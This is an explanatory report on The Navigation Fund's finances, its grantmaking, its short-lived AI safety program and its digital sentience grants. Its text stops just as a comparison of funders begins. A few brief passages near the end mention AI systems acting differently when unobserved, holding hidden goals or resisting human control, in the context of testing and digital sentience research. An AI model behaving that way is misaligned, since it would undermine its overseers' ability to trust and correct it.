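# The Navigation Fund and AI safety: its program, its grants and its place among funders

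## What is The Navigation Fund, and where does its money come from?

The Navigation Fund is a grantmaking charity in Berkeley, California. It launched in November 2023 with an endowment of about $1.3 billion from Jed McCaleb, an American programmer who made a fortune in cryptocurrency. McCaleb started Mt. Gox, an early Bitcoin exchange, and later co-founded two payment networks, Ripple and Stellar. Most of the wealth came from selling XRP, the Ripple network's currency. The network's founders had kept a large share of it.

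The Fund supports several causes. At its launch, one of them was AI safety, which it called "Safe AI". It labels its later grants in that field "Safe Transformative AI". Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Funders who worry about it mostly fund technical AI safety and AI governance. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems do what people intend and on detecting when they don't. AI governance is work on the laws, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. The Fund is separate from Navigating Transformative AI, a fund at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

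### The endowment

US tax records list the Fund as Navigation Charitable Fund. Cause IQ's *The Navigation Fund*, a profile compiled from those records, also lists the name Further Future Foundation and gives 2022 as the year of formation. For 2022 the Fund filed only a Form 990-N, a short electronic notice that charities with receipts of about $50,000 a year or less can file instead of a full return. It had little or no money at that point. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recognized its tax exemption in March 2023, according to *Navigation Charitable Fund*, an online listing of IRS data. By the end of that year the Fund had received $1.309 billion, all from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and all under the description "Sciences".

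Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund*, another profile based on tax filings, carries the figures forward a year:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,313.2 million | $19.0 million |
| Expenses, including grants | $5.1 million | $39.3 million |
| Grants | $4.1 million | $35.1 million |
| Assets at year-end | $1,308.1 million | $1,289.5 million |

The money probably arrived in the autumn of 2023, shortly before the launch. The Fund earned $4.2 million from investments that year. In 2024 it earned $19 million on a similar sum of assets, a rate at which $4.2 million would take about eleven weeks. It spent roughly twice its investment income in 2024, and its assets fell by 1.4 percent. The listing of IRS data shows a far larger revenue, $441.4 million, without a year, and this figure matches neither 2023 nor 2024 in the table. It may include the full proceeds of selling investments,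 while the other profiles count only the profit.

One person's gift might come through a community foundation for tax reasons. A community foundation is a charity that holds and distributes money for many donors, traditionally in one region. Much of that money is in donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants. A donor whose cryptocurrency has risen steeply in value can give the coins to such an account and deduct their market value from taxable income, within limits, and nobody pays capital gains tax on the rise. The foundation sells the coins and invests the proceeds, sometimes for years, until the donor recommends a grant. The foundation then approves the grant and sends the money, so the tax filings show a payment from the foundation. Giving the same coins directly to a private foundation is much less attractive because the deduction is generally limited to what the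 donor originally paid, which is next to nothing for a founder who received XRP at its creation.

McCaleb's money very likely took this route, though the tax data show only the last step. Cause IQ lists the community foundation as the source and doesn't name a person. The link to McCaleb comes from descriptions of the Fund, such as the entry *The Navigation Fund* on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

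### Public charity or private foundation?

The same entry lists the Fund as a private foundation, and Grantable labels its data as coming from Form 990-PF, the return that private foundations file. US law treats private foundations differently from public charities. A private foundation typically gets its money from one person, family or company. It must pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets each year and pay a small tax on its investment income. Neither rule applies to public charities, which have a broader base of support or a formal tie to a charity that has one.

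The filings show that the Fund is a public charity; "private foundation" is a loose description of a body with one very rich donor. Cause IQ records the return for 2023 as an ordinary Form 990, which the IRS received in November 2024. A private foundation has to file Form 990-PF however small it is, so the short notice for 2022 also suggests that the Fund is a public charity. The listing of IRS data classifies it as one. Even in Grantable's own table, the lines for "qualifying distributions" and "distributable amount" are blank, and a private foundation would have to calculate both figures for the payout rule.

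A charity with one such donor can qualify as a public charity on several possible grounds, and the listing does not give the one that applies here. Under the most common test, at least a third of a charity's support over five years must come from the general public, government or other public charities. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is itself a public charity, and grants from donor-advised funds have ordinarily counted as public support, although the IRS has considered changing that. New charities also qualify for their first five years if they can reasonably be expected to pass the test. For an entity formed in 2022, that period ends at the end of 2026.

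The Fund also raises some money from others. Through a donation platform page titled *The Navigation Fund*, it invites the public to give to a Cage-Free Fund, which passes donations to charities that campaign against battery cages for hens.

The Fund's status as a public charity affects how fast it must give money away and how much outsiders can learn about it. Its grants in 2024 came to $35.1 million, or 2.7 percent of its $1.3 billion in assets. A private foundation of that size would have had to pay out about 5 percent, or $65 million, if not at once then soon after. A public charity may also withhold its donors' names from the public copy of its tax return. It must name the US organizations to which it grants more than $5,000, but for grants abroad it need only give the region. An AI safety group in London or Prague could therefore receive a grant directly from the Fund without being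 named in the Fund's return.

### Who runs it

David Coman-Hidy, the Fund's president, previously led The Humane League, a farm animal charity. Andrea Gunn is executive vice president. Both worked full time in 2024, when Coman-Hidy was paid $360,904 and Gunn $295,626. Grantable's profile lists four more salaried staff for that year, three of them program officers. In 2023 the Fund had three employees.

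Seemay Chou, a biologist who co-founded the company Arcadia Science, chairs the board. The other members in the 2024 data are the investor Jeff Gramm and Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America. Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, sat on the board until July 2024. Board members were unpaid and worked 30 to 90 minutes a week, so the staff presumably choose the grants day to day. McCaleb, the donor, is not listed among the officers or directors, and it is unclear how much informal say he has.

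These names are from 2024. Grantable updated its profile in April 2026 but still relied on the 2024 return, so the profile would not show any leadership change after 2024.

### How it chooses grants

The Fund gives by invitation. Its staff look for organizations they want to support and ask them to apply. Granted AI's *Navigation Fund*, a grant-search listing stored in May 2026, reproduces the Fund's argument that an open call would draw applications from many groups it cannot fund, wasting hundreds or even thousands of hours of their time. Groups without an invitation can fill in an "Introduce Yourself" form to let the staff know they exist. According to Impala's *Navigation Charitable Fund*, a profile for fundraisers, the Fund takes no unsolicited proposals. Grantable advertises several "open" grants from the Fund with rolling deadlines, which seems to contradict this policy but appears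 to be an artifact of how such directories fill in their forms.

The Fund's argument about wasted hours is good but incomplete. If a funder can support one applicant in fifty, the other forty-nine have wasted time that charitable money paid for. But inviting applicants has a drawback that the Fund mentions only briefly, which is that the range of possible recipients depends on whom the program staff already know and which fields have program staff. A new group outside those networks and fields can submit only a short form, whereas an open call would have considered a full application. The Fund partly acknowledges this, writing that it has gaps in its knowledge and wants the forms to help close them.

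The Fund says it wants to fill gaps, and that it favors building up organizations and ambitious ideas that "would be severely limited without our involvement". It says it has a "large appetite for well-planned risk" and expects some projects to fail. In February 2026 its homepage, *Advancing bold solutions to the world's most urgent problems*, similarly described a focus on high-risk, high-reward projects in underfunded areas, chosen by people who have worked in the field. Many grantmakers describe themselves this way, so applicants can't learn much from the language alone about how strong a proposal must be.

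According to its homepage, the Fund also offers other philanthropists advice, pooled funds that can move quickly, and regranting, in which the Fund gives money through an intermediary that chooses or pays the final recipients. The Fund used intermediaries from the start. Cause IQ lists two payees for 2023, while the Fund counts 36 nonprofits in its description of that year's work.

By February 2026 the Fund said on its homepage that it was giving over $60 million a year. That figure covers all causes, with no breakdown to show how much goes to AI safety, and it may include money that other donors moved through the Fund's pooled vehicles. Even so, it is up steeply from $4.1 million in 2023 and $35.1 million in 2024, and is three times the early target of $20 million a year given in the EA Forum entry. In the entry that target covers all causes, but in the title of a job notice it cites, the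 same sum is for AI safety alone. If the whole $60 million came from the endowment, it would be a little under 5 percent of the assets at the end of 2024, close to what a private foundation of that size would have to distribute. A well-invested endowment can usually sustain that rate for decades.

### McCaleb's other giving

McCaleb also gives money away outside the Fund, and a recipient that thanks Jed McCaleb has not necessarily had a grant from it.

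The largest of the other channels for McCaleb's money is the Astera Institute, a research organization he founded. It is a separate nonprofit in the same city, and Intellispect's *The Nonprofit Ecosystem in Berkeley* lists it with about $2 billion in assets, compared with about $1 billion for the Fund. The two coordinate. The Fund used to run a program in open science, the effort to make research freely available, and Grantable's *Open Science Grants* reports that the program has closed and that the work will continue at Astera. McCaleb's money can therefore still support a program after it leaves the Fund, but grants from Astera should be counted as Astera's.

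McCaleb also makes personal gifts. Topos Institute's *Supporters* lists him as a major donor to the mathematics research group, alongside the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, but does not list The Navigation Fund. At least one of his gifts to Topos cannot have come from The Navigation Fund, since it dates from 2020, two years before The Navigation Fund existed. It was a $144,000 recommendation through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where independent assessors review applications from groups concerned with the long-term survival of sentient life and recommend grants. Wealthy backers, chiefly Tallinn, supply the money.

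McCaleb was one of those backers in 2020 and 2021. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list shows 23 recommended grants from McCaleb over four consecutive half-yearly rounds in that period. They total $993,000, with each round at or just under $250,000. More than $400,000 of the total was for groups that work on AI safety or governance. The largest grant, $250,000 in the last round, was for a collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Smaller grants were for AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

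So McCaleb was funding AI safety work before the Fund existed, at a few hundred thousand dollars a year. His name does not appear on the list after 2021. Other backers have since joined Tallinn, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz in 2026, but The Navigation Fund is not listed as a source of money in any round.

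## What did the Fund say it would do about AI safety, and did it keep the program?

At launch, the Fund's website listed AI safety first among its five causes, ahead of farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform, open science and climate change. In a two-sentence description of this cause, which it called "Safe AI", the Fund wrote that as AI finds more uses, it becomes crucial to develop "frameworks and systems" that make it benefit humankind. It added, "We will explore opportunities to promote altruistic and beneficial outcomes from AI." Vincent Weisser copied the text into a 2023 EA Forum post, *The Navigation Fund launched + is hiring a program officer*, where it survives.

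This was a weak commitment. The Fund described its other causes in the present tense, saying for example that it supports efforts to reduce animal suffering and invests in neglected climate initiatives, but for AI it promised only to explore. The description also leaves out what most AI safety funders worry about, such as people losing control of advanced AI or using it to cause mass harm, and it doesn't specify technical research or governance. A project that used AI to improve medical diagnosis could have fitted it. The new fund may not have decided yet what to support, and the wording left it free to go in almost any direction or to drop the subject.

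### The job advertisement and the $20 million

The Fund's recruiting was a more concrete sign of intent. Its site listed six open roles, including four for program officers, who look for and assess promising grants in a field. There was one program officer role each for Safe AI, climate, criminal justice reform and open science. Recruiting had begun by 3 November 2023, when paigem (2023) shared the open science and climate jobs in *Open positions*, a post on the forum of Pangeo, a community of earth scientists. No public copy of the Safe AI advertisement is known.

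The missing advertisement would probably settle how much the Fund meant to spend on AI safety. According to Weisser's headline, the new officer would "lead the distribution of $20M annually for AI safety", working remotely for at least $200,000 a year. The website text below the headline does not include that figure. The EA Forum entry on the Fund gave a competing figure, $20 million for all causes, which an editor later removed. The entry cites only Weisser's post and a Forbes profile of McCaleb, so it is probably not independent evidence. Its editors may have had other information or misread the headline.

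Weisser's version is somewhat more credible, and Weisser had probably seen the real advertisement. The headline includes the kind of detail that people usually take from a job advertisement, and the pay can be roughly checked. Grantable lists Jesse Marks, the program officer for farm animal welfare, as earning $157,545 in 2024. Marks started in May of that year, according to the How I Learned to Love Shrimp podcast episode *Jesse Marks on becoming a major grant maker*. Eight months at that pay works out to about $236,000 a year, which is consistent with a starting salary of $200,000 for the same kind of job.

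A budget of $20 million for one cause is also plausible for a fund of this size. By February 2026 the Fund was giving $60 million a year, an average of about $20 million for each of the three causes then on its list. But $20 million for each of the five original causes would have come to $100 million a year, or 7.7 percent of the endowment, which is a lot for a fund that is meant to last. Either AI safety would have needed a larger share than the other causes, or the Fund's total giving would have shrunk the endowment.

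The advertisement may have promised $20 million a year for AI safety, but that was a plan for someone the Fund had not yet hired. An AI program of that size would have taken more than half of the Fund's grant spending in 2024.

### Was anyone hired?

A reader commented on Weisser's post that the jobs seemed to have disappeared from the site, perhaps temporarily. The Fund might have filled them, withdrawn them or paused its search. No known source names a program officer for AI.

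The best evidence is the Fund's tax return for 2024. Grantable's profile, which draws on that return, lists two executives and, below them, program officers for criminal justice, farm animal welfare and open science, and a director of grants and operations. None has a title connected with AI. In a Form 990, a charity has to name only its directors, officers and senior managers, and up to five other employees who earned more than $100,000. The profile lists only four people who could be in that last group, so there was apparently room for a fifth. An AI program officer on $200,000 a year would have passed the threshold after six months and should have been listed.

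The Fund therefore probably didn't employ an AI program officer for most of 2024. It could have hired one in the second half of the year. A consultant or someone on another organization's payroll could also have done the work, or one of the executives could have handled AI grants. The profile shows exactly ten people, which may be the most that Grantable displays.

The lack of an AI officer doesn't show that the Fund made no AI grants, since a cause could evidently receive money before it had a specialist on staff. The Fund advertised for a climate officer at the same time as an AI officer, and the 2024 list doesn't include one either. But the climate program had already made grants in 2023, when the Fund had three employees. Grantable's *Climate Change Grants* names Liam St Louis as the program's current officer, though it is not clear when St Louis started.

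The Fund's 2023 accounts, though, show almost no money that could have gone to AI safety. Cause IQ lists $2 million for farm animal welfare, $375,000 for climate and $1.6 million for criminal justice. The first two sums add up to the $2.375 million that the Fund paid to one intermediary, Food System Innovations. The Fund's only other listed payment was $1.75 million to Vanguard Charitable for criminal justice reform. The Fund had launched only that November, which would explain why the AI program had not started giving.

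There is no known AI strategy either. By contrast, the farm animal strategy was on the Fund's website when Marks appeared on the podcast in December 2024, about seven months into the job. One of the hosts praised the Fund as one of very few funders in the field to publish both its priorities and what it won't support. The climate program has published similar guidance. For example, it backs research on emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, but won't pay to deploy them.

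The farm animal program's published strategy closely reflects its program officer's own thinking. Marks explained on the podcast that the program had looked for gaps left by other funders and decided to build the movement's long-term power and help small groups grow. If the Fund generally leaves strategy to its program officers, an AI program without one would have had no strategy to publish, and AI safety groups would have had no way of knowing whether the Fund preferred technical research, policy work or something else.

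### How the list of causes changed

The Fund removed AI safety from its list of causes within about twenty months of the launch. The table shows the causes on five dates. The dates after the launch come from third-party notices and stored copies, so the Fund may have made each change earlier.

| | Late 2023 | Mid-2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI | Yes | No | No | No | No |
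| Digital sentience | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Open science | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Farm animal welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal justice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear safety | No | No | No | No | Through a partner |

*The Navigation Fund: AI for Open Science*, a notice to researchers about a call for proposals that closed on 15 July 2025, again lists five causes, but with digital sentience in place of Safe AI. Work on digital sentience asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and what would follow if they did. It differs from AI safety, which is mostly about harm that AI might do to people. The two overlap, though. For instance, a rule against shutting down a possibly sentient system could make a dangerous one harder to control.

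The Fund's interests may have begun to change in 2024, when it paid a public relations firm $47,000 for logistics on a digital sentience project. In May 2025 it joined two other funders, Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures, in a "Digital Sentience Consortium", announced on the EA Forum in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*.

The call for proposals offered grants of up to $500,000 for AI tools that help scientists with tasks such as peer review or reusing data. It gave priority to the ethical use of AI but was part of the open science program, so a grant from the Fund with "AI" in its title is not necessarily for AI safety.

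Digital sentience also appears to have been dropped by November 2025. A copy of The Navigation Fund's homepage stored on 2 November lists four causes, and neither AI safety nor digital sentience is among them. That copy was on another website and may already have been out of date, so its list could even predate the digital sentience program. The Fund's homepage as stored on 28 February 2026 no longer includes open science, which leaves three causes. Granted AI's May 2026 copy of the Fund's grants page lists the same three, along with support for nuclear safety through a partnership with Longview.

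Granted AI titles its listing "AI Safety and Governance" and describes the Fund as a supporter of technical safety research and AI policy. The text it reproduces from the Fund mentions neither, so the title is probably outdated or the directory's own invention. A group that relied on the listing could waste time pursuing a program the Fund no longer advertises.

None of these lists uses the name "Safe Transformative AI", the label on the Fund's AI safety grants from about 2024. The Fund may have renamed its program after the launch and removed it before mid-2025, or the name may have been only a category for its grants. The name is more specific than the launch text, and it suggests that someone at the Fund had shifted their focus from the general benefits of AI toward the far more powerful systems that most AI safety funders worry about.

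### What happened to the program?

The departures of digital sentience and open science are publicly explained, as both moved to McCaleb's Astera Institute. By the end of January 2026, Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* included a note that the Fund "has transferred this work to the Astera Institute to continue its development". The same note appears in its *Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. No such notice is known for AI safety.

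There is little evidence that the AI safety program moved to Astera too, although the institute would be an obvious new home for it, since McCaleb co-founded Astera with Seemay Chou, the chair of the Fund's board. McCaleb and Chou (2026) announced in *Sharpening Astera's focus* that the institute would concentrate on two areas, intelligence and AI-enabled life sciences. The work on intelligence includes studying how brains compute and what might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. This is research toward building AGI, and the announcement mentions neither AI safety nor the Fund.

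Astera, McCaleb's institute, lists a physicist, Steve Byrnes, who uses neuroscience in his work on AGI safety. So Astera has supported some AI safety research, but nothing connects Byrnes's work there with the Fund's program.

The Fund hands nuclear safety to a partner, but it probably has no similar arrangement for AI safety. Its grants page mentions the nuclear partnership even though nuclear safety is not one of its three main causes, so the Fund would probably have mentioned an AI partnership too. Longview would be a natural choice for one, since it works on risks from both AI and nuclear weapons.

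The Fund is unlikely to still be running a full AI safety program without publicizing it. As an invitation-only funder, it doesn't need to advertise, but it publishes the priorities of its other programs on its website and would probably do the same for this one.

Occasional grants are more plausible. The Fund could support an AI safety group through a pooled fund or regranting without having a program for the field. A payment to an AI safety group in 2025 or 2026 might also be the last instalment of an older grant. According to Grantable, when the Fund closed its open science program, it gave existing grantees an address for questions about "ongoing grants", so its payments can continue after a program closes.

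The Fund most likely made some AI safety grants starting in 2024, never built a specialist team, and dropped the cause before the summer of 2025. If so, its reasons are unknown. It may have failed to find the right program officer, decided that other funders were already supporting the field well enough, or concluded that digital sentience was more neglected.

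## Which AI grants can be documented?

Only one AI-related grant from the Fund has a known recipient, amount and date. In May 2024 the Fund gave $5 million to New York University for a center that studies the moral status of animals and AI systems. The grant is not for AI safety in the usual sense, and no recipient of an AI safety grant from the Fund is known by name.

The Navigation Fund has probably given grants to AI safety organizations, since it has a label for such grants, "Safe Transformative AI". Its online grant database should list them, but attempts to open it in late 2026 failed. General searches found no AI safety organization that names the Fund as a funder, though checking every group's funder page might find some. The remaining evidence comes from tax filings and announcements by recipients and partners.

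| | Date | Amount from the Fund | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety (technical research, governance or field-building) | Unknown | None documented | Unknown |
| NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy | May 2024 | $5 million | Research on the moral status of animals and AI |
| Digital Sentience Consortium | 2025 | Not published | Fellowships and projects on whether AI could be sentient |
| AI for Open Science | 2025 | Up to $500,000 per project, total not published | AI tools for scientists |

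### What the tax filings show

The Fund made grants of $39.2 million in its first two years, and about 99 percent of the money went to three organizations.

| Recipient | 2023 | 2024 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard Charitable | $1.75 million | about $15.35 million | $17.1 million |
| Humane America Animal Foundation | $2.375 million | $14.24 million | $16.6 million |
| New York University | none | $5 million | $5 million |
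| Others, not named | none | about $0.5 million | about $0.5 million |
| Total | $4.1 million | $35.1 million | $39.2 million |

These figures come from profiles compiled from the returns. Cause IQ lists the payments for 2023, and Impala gives two-year totals for the three recipients. Grantable's *Humane America Animal Foundation* shows what that charity received each year. The 2024 figure for Vanguard Charitable and the sum for unnamed recipients come from subtraction. They are probably about right, because the median second-year grant reported by Impala, $14.8 million, is halfway between the 2024 figures for Vanguard Charitable and Humane America.

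Cause IQ lists the recipient of the $2.375 million payment as Food System Innovations, while Grantable lists it as Humane America. Both names refer to the same organization. Charity Navigator's *Humane America Animal Foundation* describes Food System Innovations as the foundation's main program, which works for a more humane and sustainable food system. Anyone who adds up the Fund's grants from several databases could easily count this payment twice.

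The Fund made nine grants in 2024. If each went to a different organization, six unnamed recipients shared about $500,000, an average of about $85,000 each. A few of them could be AI safety groups, where $85,000 might pay one researcher for several months.

It is unclear whether the $35.1 million includes grants to groups abroad. If it doesn't, they must be part of the other $4.2 million that the Fund spent in 2024. The Fund paid $1.3 million of this to the six staff members listed in that year's return, which left $2.9 million for any foreign grants, offices, consultants and other staff.

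The Fund paid AI safety groups at most about $3.4 million directly in 2024, and probably far less. Even if all its money for Vanguard Charitable was also meant for AI safety, the total would be below $19 million. The Fund therefore can't have run the $20 million-a-year program that Weisser's post described in 2024, unless part of the money went through a farm animal charity.

### Why the final recipients are hard to see

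The Fund wrote in its return that it had supported 36 nonprofits in 2023: 17 working on farm animal welfare, 14 on criminal justice and five on climate change. None of them appears in Cause IQ's list of payees, because all the money went to the two intermediaries. A grant made to an AI safety group in the same way would also be missing from the list.

Vanguard Charitable is especially hard to see through. It manages donor-advised funds, and Grantable's *Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program* records 24,269 grants worth $3.0 billion in 2024. Suppose that the Fund wanted to give $300,000 to an AI safety group through an account there. The steps would be as follows:

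1. The Fund pays money into the account. Its tax return lists Vanguard Charitable as the recipient.
2. The Fund recommends a grant to the AI safety group. Vanguard Charitable checks that the group is eligible and sends the money.
3. Vanguard Charitable's return lists the $300,000 among its thousands of other grants, without saying whose account it came from.
4. The group reports the money as a contribution, but it can leave the donor's name out of the public copy of its return.

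A reader with all three returns still could not connect the Fund with the group. The group might thank the Fund on its website, or the Fund might publish the grant, but neither has to.

The payments to Humane America show the same problem. Vanguard Charitable paid it $323,500 in 2023 and $715,000 in 2024, both times "for recipient's exempt purpose", which could describe almost any donation. Some of this might be the Fund's money arriving by a second route. But Vanguard Charitable also paid Humane America about $123,000 in 2021, before the Fund existed, so at least one other donor had used the same channel.

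The Fund may have used intermediaries to save its staff work. It had three employees in 2023, and an intermediary could check and pay dozens of small charities for them. The grants to the 36 nonprofits averaged only about $110,000. The Fund also describes regranting as a normal part of its work, so using intermediaries isn't a sign that it was hiding anything.

The 2023 payment to Vanguard Charitable for criminal justice reform was slightly larger than the total the Fund reported granting in that field. The difference may still have been in the account at the end of the year.

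The 2024 payment was almost nine times as large, and its purpose is unknown. It may have covered several causes. The Fund had a program officer for open science that year, but none of the three named recipients is an open science organization. If that program was making sizable grants, they probably went through Vanguard Charitable, and AI safety grants could have gone the same way.

The money that went to Humane America is easier to follow. The Fund supplied about 85 percent of the grants to Humane America that Grantable records for 2024, so the charity's grants are a fair guide to what the Fund's money paid for. According to Kindora's *Humane America Animal Foundation*, a profile of the charity's grantmaking, it gave $1,505,000 to Food Solution Action in 2024 and $755,000 to The Humane League, the farm animal charity that the Fund's president used to lead. Kindora describes the rest of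 its work as farm animal welfare, alternative proteins, consumer research and advice to donors. AI safety would not fit with that work, although the Fund sent its first climate grants through the same charity.

The returns also appear late. The 2023 return reached the IRS in mid-November 2024, and on the same schedule the 2025 return would not arrive until November 2026. The profiles stop at 2024, so they miss the period in which the Fund's giving grew to more than $60 million a year.

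The absence of AI safety recipients from the filings is therefore weak evidence that the Fund made no such grants. The lack of public thanks from AI safety groups is somewhat better evidence, at least against large grants. Many of these groups list their funders, and a grant of several million dollars would make the Fund one of the main supporters of all but the largest. A general search would probably have found some trace of a grant that size, but it could easily have missed a few grants of $50,000 or $100,000.

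### The NYU endowment

The $5 million for NYU is the only large payment in the filings whose final use is clear. Impala lists no purpose for it, but according to the center's announcement, *Announcing a $6,000,000 endowment for NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy*, the endowment was set up in May 2024 with $5 million from The Navigation Fund and $1 million from Polaris Ventures. The recipient, amount and year match, so this is almost certainly the same money. *NYU Receives $6 Million for Mind, Ethics, & Policy Center* (2024), published on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, gives the same figures.

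The philosopher Jeff Sebo, who also directs NYU's Center for Environmental and Animal Protection, leads the center. It grew out of a program that NYU started in the fall of 2022, and it studies which nonhumans are conscious or sentient and what moral, legal and political status they should have. In the sense most common in this field, a being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. The center studies both animals and AI systems, and there is no public breakdown of the money between them.

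The $5 million gift is an endowment, which a university normally invests, spending only a few percent of it each year. At 4 to 5 percent, the full $6 million would provide $240,000 to $300,000 a year, enough for perhaps two or three researchers. The center should have that income permanently, even though the Fund has since stopped working on digital sentience.

It is unclear which of the Fund's programs paid for this grant. Digital sentience was not among the causes the Fund announced at launch, and the grant would fit under either AI or farm animal welfare. If the Fund counted it under AI, its AI program's largest known grant was for work on animals and on protecting AI systems.

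The Fund may also have supported *The Edge of Sentience*, a 2024 book by the philosopher Jonathan Birch about how to treat beings that might be sentient. Such a grant does not appear in any of the filings or announcements described here, and no amount is known.

### The Digital Sentience Consortium

*Digital sentience funding opportunities*, the announcement of the Fund's 2025 consortium with Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures, estimates that only a few dozen people were working on digital sentience full time. It calls the approach "hits-based", which means funding many projects in the hope that a few succeed well enough to justify the rest. Applications for all three kinds of funding closed on 9 July 2025.

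The one- or two-year research fellowships were for people with a doctorate or similar experience, mostly in technical fields such as computer science and neuroscience. A fellow at a university would earn $55,000 to $100,000 a year, plus benefits and a research budget, while one funded directly would receive $80,000 to $125,000. Longview Philanthropy suggested topics such as finding signs of consciousness in a system's computations and testing whether AI models can report reliably on their own internal states.

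Career transition fellowships paid people to move into the field. Longview's examples included a student, an AI researcher, a communications professional and a civil servant. Fellows of both kinds would be invited to an annual summit at the NYU center the Fund had endowed, so the two grants supported the same small community.

In Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, the consortium also invited proposals for applied work. It offered to help start new organizations and mentorship schemes modeled on those that train AI safety researchers. It was also interested in how political systems might respond to AI with preferences of its own, and in how to discuss the subject with the public. According to the request, the funders preferred people who approached the issue sensibly over advocates of a particular view.

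None of these documents shows how much each funder contributed or who received the money. Longview hosted the consortium and handled the applications, and applicants had to live in countries where Longview could make grants. The Fund may therefore have paid its share to Longview, in which case its 2025 tax return would list Longview and not the fellows. The Fund could also have picked some of the applicants and paid them itself.

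Longview also set up its own fund for research and public education on whether AI systems could be conscious or sentient, according to Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*. In 2026 Longview invited another round of applications, this time on "digital minds", and its *Request for Proposals* closed on 24 July. By then The Navigation Fund had handed its digital sentience work to the Astera Institute, and it is not clear whether either organization took part in the round.

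### Is digital sentience work a kind of AI safety?

Technical AI safety and digital sentience work have different aims, and success in one doesn't imply success in the other. Someone who works on digital sentience would mainly worry about an AI system that was miserable, even if it was completely obedient and harmless to people. A technical safety researcher would see no need to fix that system, but would want to fix one that could cause a catastrophe, even if it had no experiences.

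They can also disagree about the same experiment. Safety researchers sometimes deceive a model about its situation to see how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, and they may then retrain it to remove the behavior they don't like. This is good practice if the model has no experiences, but if it does, the researchers may be harming it, and someone has to decide whether the benefit to people justifies that.

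Research on some of the consortium's topics would still help with safety. If researchers could tell whether a model's reports about itself were accurate, they could use those reports to look for hidden goals as well as suffering. The consortium also invited work on trade or negotiation between humans and AI. An AI system that could get some of what it wanted through a deal might have less reason to resist human control.

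But the list of ideas also included economic and political rights for AI systems, and giving those rights to a dangerous system that only seemed sentient would be a bad mistake. The consortium knew of such conflicts and looked for applicants who understood how digital sentience relates to existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.

These grants overlap with AI safety, but too little to count as AI safety funding. Most of the work would be worth doing even if AI posed no danger to people, and some of the NYU center's research is about animals. Including the $5 million would make the Fund's AI safety total look substantial when it has no documented AI safety grants.

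### The AI for Open Science call

The Fund's other AI-related offer in 2025 was for using AI in research. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply, in fields such as biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. *The Navigation Fund: AI for Open Science* says that projects should make science faster and more transparent, for example by improving metadata, the descriptions that help people find and reuse a dataset. Applicants had to serve a specific group of scientists and make their work openly available. The Fund favored partnerships with established resources such as PubMed, a database of medical research papers.

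In the call, "transparency and trust" refers to trust in science, not to AI safety. A tool that helps a journal check its papers doesn't help keep a powerful AI system under control. A tool that speeds up research in general might even speed up AI development, although software for cleaning up metadata would hardly affect it.

The winning projects and the amount the Fund spent on them are not known. The deadline was six days after the one for the digital sentience grants, so that summer the Fund was inviting proposals both on what AI could do for science and on whether AI could suffer. No similar call for AI safety is known.

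## How does the Fund compare with other AI safety funders?

In December 2024, Benjamin Todd expected the Fund to become a significant AI safety donor. Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* of having heard that new donors were "starting to make larger grants", and gave McCaleb's Navigation Fund as the example. Todd had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and was well placed to hear such news, but the information was secondhand and Todd named no grant. The news may have been about the Fund's gift to NYU seven months earlier.

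### Why another large donor mattered in 2024

Todd estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which was advised by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Todd wrote that groups Good Ventures supported often got 80 percent of their funding from it, so a single decision could close them.

Good Ventures had also just withdrawn from several areas, which it said made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one field it supported. According to Todd, they included digital sentience, many Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high school students, and the rationality community, a network around the website LessWrong that has long worried about AI. Good Ventures also gave little or nothing to many think tanks outside the United States, which didn't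 want to appear under American influence, or to groups that Open Philanthropy thought were not effective enough.

A cut that saved Good Ventures little could badly hurt a field as small as digital sentience. Todd guessed that groups in the neglected areas had access to only about a quarter of the available money. As a result, a project there had to look 1.5 to 3 times as good as one elsewhere to get a grant.

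The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried to fill some of the gaps. It had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round but gave over $19 million. Even then, it published a list of groups that would have received more if it had another $5 million or $10 million to give. A new donor with $20 million a year could have funded everything on that list with half of one year's budget.

Good Ventures' spending was also unlikely to keep growing quickly. Open Philanthropy explained in *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders had intended, and that Open Philanthropy was now also working with other donors.

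The Fund helped in some of the areas that Good Ventures left. It committed to supporting insect welfare research at the think tank Rethink Priorities through 2026. In digital sentience, it gave to the NYU center and joined the 2025 consortium, both times alongside Macroscopic Ventures (formerly Polaris Ventures). But no known grant from the Fund went to the think tanks or technical research groups on Todd's list. By October 2025, Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds and was considering more right-of-center AI policy work, so some of the gaps had narrowed.

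### The funders in 2026

The field has far more money now. The November edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from the project-funding platform Manifund, covers 13 funders. They gave about $566 million in 2025, and Manifund expects them to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The table compares the Fund with five of them.

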